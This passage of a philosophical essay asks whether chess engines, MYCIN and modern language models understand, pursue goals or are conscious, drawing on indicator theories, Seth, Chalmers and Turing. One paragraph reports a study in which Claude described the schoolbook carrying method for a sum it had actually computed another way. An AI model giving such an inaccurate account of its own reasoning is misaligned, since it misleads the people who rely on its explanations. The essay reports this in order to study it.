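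People have blind spots too, as when generations of pupils missed the mirror-image proof about triangles. But someone who has lost one ring of stones and heard why can watch for rings of other shapes in the next game. KataGo needed retraining, and even then it could still lose to a variation. Judging whether stones are about to die is a basic skill, so the gap is surprising in such a strong player. It counts against the claim that KataGo understands captures in general, but KataGo may still understand many ordinary positions very well.

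### Three levels of understanding in language models

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that some of what researchers have found inside language models counts as understanding. They hold that understanding consists in seeing connections, and they divide it into three levels.

Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers found a pattern of activations in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in descriptions and in pictures. When they strengthened this pattern, the model brought up the bridge whatever the subject, and even named it when asked for the most fattening food at McDonald's.

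State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of facts that change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained 64 probes, one for each square, and could read the whole position from the model's activations almost perfectly. When they altered the activations so that, for example, a square counted as empty, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board. This showed that the model used the information about the board to make its predictions.

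Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers and subtract 113 whenever the sum reached 113 or more, so 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples it began to get nearly all the new ones right. It had come to represent each number as a fraction of a full turn. Turning 55/113 of the way round a circle and then another 71/113 takes you once round and 13/113 further, which gives the answer without a separate subtraction. The network began much like LOOK-UP, the table of falling objects, and became more like EQUATION.

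Beckmann and Queloz don't think this makes language models understand as people do. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they look for a small number of principles that cover many cases. A language model can run many partial methods side by side. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that puts the total at roughly 92 and others that work out the last digit, and together they give 95. In a related 2025 paper, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, report that when they asked the model how it had done such a sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also described a plausible method they had not used.

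Even Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to rest on many local rules, including some that apply only after a move to a particular square. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that having few principles may be useful to creatures with little working memory rather than necessary for understanding. But a single principle also covers cases that nobody has met before. If KataGo judges groups with a collection of methods that work on ordinary shapes, its trouble with rings is unsurprising.

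The early programs fit Beckmann and Queloz's levels unevenly. Wang's theorem prover had compact principles for "and", "or" and "not", which logicians had supplied, and could apply them to new statements. MYCIN had many connections between facts but few of the principles that explained them. It had almost nothing at the conceptual level, because a physician had to recognise an illness in its different forms and type in the right word. Beckmann and Queloz treat each level as building on the one below, but a program whose makers supply its concepts can have some of the higher levels without forming the lower ones.

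### What breadth changes

McDermott's objection that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent was reasonable for every program of its time, but it doesn't apply to the general models of 2026. A single model can solve research-level problems in mathematics, answer medical questions, write programs and discuss a game of chess. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers had traced some of the mechanisms Claude models use to add numbers, suggest diagnoses and plan a poem.

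A model that can do many tasks is not necessarily reliable. In a 2026 review, Chen and colleagues warn that AI systems still regularly fail in ways that suggest a gap between matching patterns and deeper understanding, and that people often discover this gap only after serious errors in medicine or law. Anyone judging a model also has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its tools, as with MYCIN and its physician. If a general model uses a calculator to do a sum or a chess program to choose a move, its success shows less about its own grasp of arithmetic or chess.

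The new models show that a machine made of unintelligent steps need not be narrow, that it can acquire concepts nobody wrote down for it, and that it can give reasons as well as answers. A general model can explain why tetracycline stains a child's teeth, which MYCIN could not. Anyone who argued that the early programs lacked understanding because computers could never do these things needs a different argument.

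But none of this changes what the early programs could do. The comparison makes them look worse to people who judge understanding by breadth or by the ability to explain, because it shows what a program with more of either is like. It changes very little for people who credited them with a little understanding of a small field, since later programs did not reduce whatever understanding of chess Deep Blue had in 1997.

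The new models only partly support Simon and Newell. Programs did become general, but mainly through training networks on huge amounts of text, not through symbol structures that people had designed. These networks run on digital computers, so they don't refute the idea that a symbol-processing machine can act with general intelligence. But they do suggest that success at single tasks in the 1950s and 1960s was poor evidence of how a machine would achieve it.

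Searle's objection still applies to programs that learn their own concepts. Someone could work through a trained network's calculations by hand without knowing what any of the numbers meant, just as the man in Searle's room follows rules for Chinese symbols. Searle would say that training only changes where the rules come from. The objections that the programs had nothing at stake and no experiences also still apply, because neither a probe for king safety nor a good answer about antibiotics shows whether a program has anything at stake or experiences anything.

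## Does having a goal amount to caring, and did the programs have experience?

Deep Blue kept choosing the move with the highest score, whatever Kasparov did to stop it from winning. Gelernter was sure that it did not want to win, but anyone who saw only the moves would find it natural to say that it did.

### Playing to win

People recognise what others want partly by watching them pursue the same result in different ways. A chess player whose attack on the king is blocked, for example, might try to win a pawn instead. Deep Blue also changed its plans in this way, so it counts as having a goal under Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, wanting to win at chess is little more than reliably choosing moves that lead to winning.

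In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of scientific theories of consciousness, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter standard for pursuing goals. A system's outputs must affect what it receives next, and it must have learned to choose outputs that bring it closer to a goal. They take the learning requirement from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system acts only if its own sensitivity to the benefits of its behavior explains that behavior. A thermostat fails this standard because its designers fixed its responses.

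Deep Blue chose its moves to reach a goal, and those moves changed the positions it faced next, but it did not learn from its results. AlphaZero did learn from its results, so it meets the standard. A draughts program that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote in the 1950s arguably meets it too, because it adjusted its own scoring formula by playing against itself.

Even a system that has learned to reach a goal may not care whether it does. If engineers had reversed the sign of Deep Blue's scores in the middle of a game, so that it favored losing positions, nothing in it would have resisted the change, whereas a player who wants to win would refuse a drug that made her want to lose. This shows that Deep Blue was not attached to its goal, but it may still have had one, since someone can want a cup of tea without wanting to keep wanting it.

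MYCIN's goal was further from anything its users cared about. It could not represent death, so it could not aim to keep the patient alive. Its rules did reflect concern for patients, but that concern belonged to the physicians, who gave higher numbers to infections that would be dangerous to miss.

### Accepting a draw

In his essay for MIT Technology Review, Dennett wrote that the best computer chess was almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers did not know when to accept a draw. They can't be bored or embarrassed, or worry about losing other players' respect. A person who offers a draw may be tired or have better things to do. Dennett wrote that offering or accepting a draw, or resigning, is the one decision that connects chess to the real world, where life is short. A computer can imitate the decision by following an arbitrary rule, or its handlers can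 step in.

Deep Blue had a rule for valuing draws, but its human team responded to draw offers. When Kasparov offered a draw in the fifth game of the 1996 match, the team declined, and Deep Blue lost. Kasparov's feelings may have lost him half a point in the 1997 rematch, when he resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon decided he could have drawn.

The Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* describes a meeting with Kasparov in 1999, when he was still furious about losing to Deep Blue. "Machine cannot beat me!" he shouted. The article contrasts him with the computer, which had "no anxieties, no remorse".

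Dennett did not think this made computer chess any less real. Nobody can intimidate a computer, so anyone who beats one has to do so fairly. Players also usually agree to draws for reasons that have more to do with sleep, money or reputation than with chess. Deep Blue's indifference to these things shows that it cared about nothing outside the game, but it could still have had a very simple want within it. Anyone who denies it even that want has to explain where caring comes from.

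### Bodies that must keep themselves alive

One account starts with what it takes to stay alive. Unlike a stone, a living cell lasts only as long as it keeps taking in material and repairing itself. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." Some things are therefore good or bad for an organism whether or not anyone else is interested in it. Sugar, for instance, is food for a bacterium because of what the bacterium needs. Butlin and colleagues quote the philosopher Evan Thompson, who argues that a living system, by producing itself, acquires a point of view on its surroundings and determines what counts as information for it.

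Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, suggests how feelings could develop from this. He thinks a brain's first job is to keep its body alive, which it does by predicting the body's condition and acting to keep it within safe limits. If blood oxygen is lower than predicted, for example, the brain can make the body breathe harder. These predictions serve mainly to control the body, whereas vision serves mainly to find out what is there. Seth thinks this is why emotions and moods, which reflect how well things are going for the body, feel good or bad. He does not claim that every living thing has feelings, and he admits in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that he has no conclusive argument for his position and that most researchers do not share it.

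On this account, Deep Blue had nothing at stake. Its power supply did not depend on its results, and IBM retired it after it won. MYCIN would have run just as well after recommending the wrong drug for every patient.

But people also care about things that don't help them survive, and some die for those things. A defender of the biological account can say that these concerns developed from bodily ones. If so, caring can extend well beyond the bodily needs it began with, and the defender has to explain why it could not begin with something else in a machine. Butlin and colleagues likewise see no clear reason to treat a system that acts to maintain itself differently from one that pursues some other goal.

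They illustrate the difficulty by describing a system that works to keep a measure of its energy from falling too low. One version would shut down if the measure reached zero, while another gets its power from an operator whatever the measure reads. Both could carry out the same computations. Anyone who thinks only the first has something at stake must therefore accept that a system's computations alone do not determine whether it cares.

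It is also not enough for a machine to look after its own power supply. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but if it doesn't get there, someone can charge it the next day and it will work as before, whereas an organism that goes without energy for long enough falls apart. The biological account and Dretske's standard can also lead to opposite conclusions. A plant has to keep itself alive, but Dretske thought that its responses had evolved and were not learned. AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal, but its existence did not depend on that goal. Deep Blue had no life to maintain and had not learned to pursue a goal, so both accounts count against it.

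### Jefferson's demand and Turing's reply

In his 1949 lecture "The Mind of Mechanical Man", the Manchester brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made feeling the test for machines, before any of the early programs existed. He would not accept that a machine equaled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. He did not believe any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "grief when its valves fuse". He thought it would be easy to build a machine that signaled such feelings, and that doing so would prove nothing.

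Turing replied in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950. He argued that, on Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same reasoning applies to other people. We follow the polite convention that everyone thinks, without ever checking directly. Turing proposed asking the machine questions about its sonnet, such as why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss good answers as an easy trick. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but in a passage quoted by Seth, he says that he does not think "these mysteries need to be solved" before we can answer his question about machines.

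Turing was right that we can't inspect another person's experience. But we have more evidence about people than their answers, because their brains are like ours and developed in the same way. If pain makes one person wince, it probably makes another wince too. This reasoning doesn't apply to Deep Blue, whose chips have very little in common with a brain.

The Turing test would not have helped determine whether Deep Blue or MYCIN had experiences, because neither could have taken it. Deep Blue could not discuss its games, and MYCIN could explain only which rules it was using. Neither showed the emotion that leads some people to believe chatbots have feelings. Any evidence that they had experiences would have to come from how they worked.

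### Indicators of consciousness

Butlin and colleagues propose a way to use such evidence. They use scientific theories about which processes make people conscious to derive 14 indicators to look for in a machine. They treat a system with more of the indicators as a better candidate for consciousness, though some indicators provide little evidence on their own. A successor paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also uses indicators to determine how confident to be that a system is conscious, and allows for new ones from future theories.

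The verdicts in this table come from applying the 2023 review's list to Deep Blue and MYCIN, which the review itself does not assess.

| Theory | What it requires, roughly | Deep Blue | MYCIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Perception in which signals loop back and form an organised scene | No perception; an operator entered the moves | No perception; a physician entered the findings |
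| Global workspace | Specialised parts that compete to put information into a small store open to all of them | Many chips working at once, but no such store | A shared store, but no competition to enter it |
| Higher-order | A process that checks which of the system's perceptions are reliable | None | Numbers for uncertainty about the patient, but no check on its own perceptions |
| Attention schema | A model that predicts the system's own attention and helps control it | Rules for searching some lines further, but no such model | A record of its reasoning, but no such model |
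| Predictive processing | Perception that works by correcting predictions | None | None |
| Agency and embodiment | Learning to pursue goals, and modelling how one's actions affect what one senses | A goal and a model of the effects of moves, but no learning from games | A goal, but no learning from cases and no model of the effects of treatment |

MYCIN comes closest to meeting an indicator of consciousness in the global workspace row. According to global workspace theory, many brain processes run without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that holds only a little at a time and makes it available to the other processes. Bernard Baars, who proposed the theory in the 1980s, drew on AI programs whose parts communicated through a shared "blackboard". MYCIN was somewhat similar in that it kept its findings and conclusions where any rule could use them.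 But a new finding did not have to push anything else out, and MYCIN tried its rules one at a time.

MYCIN's certainty factors could also suggest that it monitored its own reliability, but the physician judged how reliable an observation was before she typed in "8 out of 10". That judgement matters because, according to the most relevant higher-order theory, a perception becomes conscious when another process in the brain treats it as a reliable signal and not as noise. The program could not detect a misread slide, and it accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient.

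Deep Blue predicted how each move would change the board, but that may not be enough to satisfy the embodiment part of the last row. Butlin and colleagues discuss a similar case, AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. They call it an agent but do not count it as embodied. When someone turns her head, what she sees changes in a direct and systematic way, whereas the next position in Go, as in chess, also depends on the opponent.

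Neither program had a combination of indicators that would be enough for consciousness under any of these theories. How much this matters depends on how good the theories are, and they are based mostly on research on humans. Butlin and colleagues also assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness whatever machine performs them. Searle and Seth reject this assumption, but if they are right, Deep Blue is even less likely to have been conscious.

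Butlin and colleagues leave out integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. They report that its supporters think digital computers are unlikely to be conscious whatever programs they run. *AI and Consciousness* instead takes the theory to imply that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. Applying the theory to Deep Blue would first require settling this disagreement.

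The closest published test of an early program is of ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in the 1960s by rearranging what people typed. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, asked experts how likely various systems were to have certain properties, and combined the answers using 13 views of consciousness. Their model has 206 indicators, including being made of carbon and having a model of oneself. They found evidence against consciousness in the language models of 2024, and much stronger evidence against it in ELIZA.

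This result is not completely independent of what people already believed about ELIZA. In the discussion of *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways*, one of the model's builders says they initially gave every system a one-in-six chance of being conscious, and would probably have reconsidered that figure if the model had given very implausible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA. But because all the systems started with the same figure, it does not explain why the evidence against consciousness was weaker for language models.

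### Chalmers's thermostat

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most serious reason to doubt these negative verdicts in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He thought that a physical account of the brain could not by itself explain why the brain's workings come with experience. Time's *Can Machines Think?* outlines his tentative solution, that information has both a physical and an experiential side. A complex pattern of information, such as that in a human brain, would then come with complex experience, and a very simple pattern might come with very simple experience.

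Chalmers applied this idea to a thermostat with three states, which turn on the heating, turn on the cooling or do neither. He suggested that each state might come with its own extremely simple experience, without any thought or sense of self. To make this seem less absurd, he asked where experience would disappear as we moved from people to mice, slugs and still simpler systems. Any stopping point seems arbitrary.

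McCarthy had also used a thermostat with three states, but he attributed beliefs to it and said nothing about experience. Chalmers's version is harder to test because the experiences would not affect what the thermostat does. The indicator theories also give non-arbitrary points at which to stop attributing experience to simpler systems. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a slug has experiences only if something in its nervous system works like a workspace. Chalmers can answer that these theories describe which information people are conscious of, but don't explain why any of it comes with experience.

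If Chalmers is right, Deep Blue probably had some kind of experience, but so did the pocket calculator that Searle compared it to. Even then, there would be no reason to think that Deep Blue's experience was of chess, or that winning felt better to it than losing.

### Ability, experience and understanding

Even if Deep Blue had experiences, it would not follow that it understood chess. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs that an Egyptologist could read but she cannot. She is conscious and has a goal, but the inscription has no meaning for her. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and a goal are not enough for understanding. The copier would also have to treat the inscription as something that can be true or false and be able to recognise a mistake in what it says.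 This is close to Haugeland's idea of being answerable for mistakes.

The example shows only that a conscious being can fail to understand the particular symbols in front of her. She still understands other things, since she knows what copying is and can probably tell that one of the signs is a bird. A newborn baby is a better example of a being that might be conscious without understanding anything. The early programs add nothing to this argument, because no one has shown that they had experiences.

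Searle, by contrast, told a reporter that intelligence requires consciousness. If he was right, showing that Deep Blue had no experiences would also show that it did not understand chess. The early programs don't provide a test of this claim either, because people disagree about whether they understood anything. Someone who thinks Wang's theorem prover had a small grasp of "not" would call it a counterexample, and Searle would reply that it had no such grasp.

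Evidence from people is slightly more useful. Chess experts can recognise a check in a position shown too briefly for them to see consciously, so at least part of what makes up their understanding works without experience. But they have experiences the rest of the time, and Searle could say the unconscious part counts as understanding only because of this.

The early programs give some reason to doubt that ability is a sign of experience. Seth thinks people connect the two because they know they are conscious and like to think they are intelligent. He adds that they do this selectively. As far as he knows, nobody has claimed that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it works in much the same way as the language models that some people think have feelings.

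Deep Blue led Hofstadter to stop treating good chess as a sign of thought. It also gives a similar reason to stop treating good chess as a sign of experience, since it played at Kasparov's level without the processes that the indicator theories connect with consciousness. Someone who accepts Chalmers's view can still say that Deep Blue was conscious, but not on the grounds that it played chess well, because on that view a thermostat, which can't play chess, would be conscious too.
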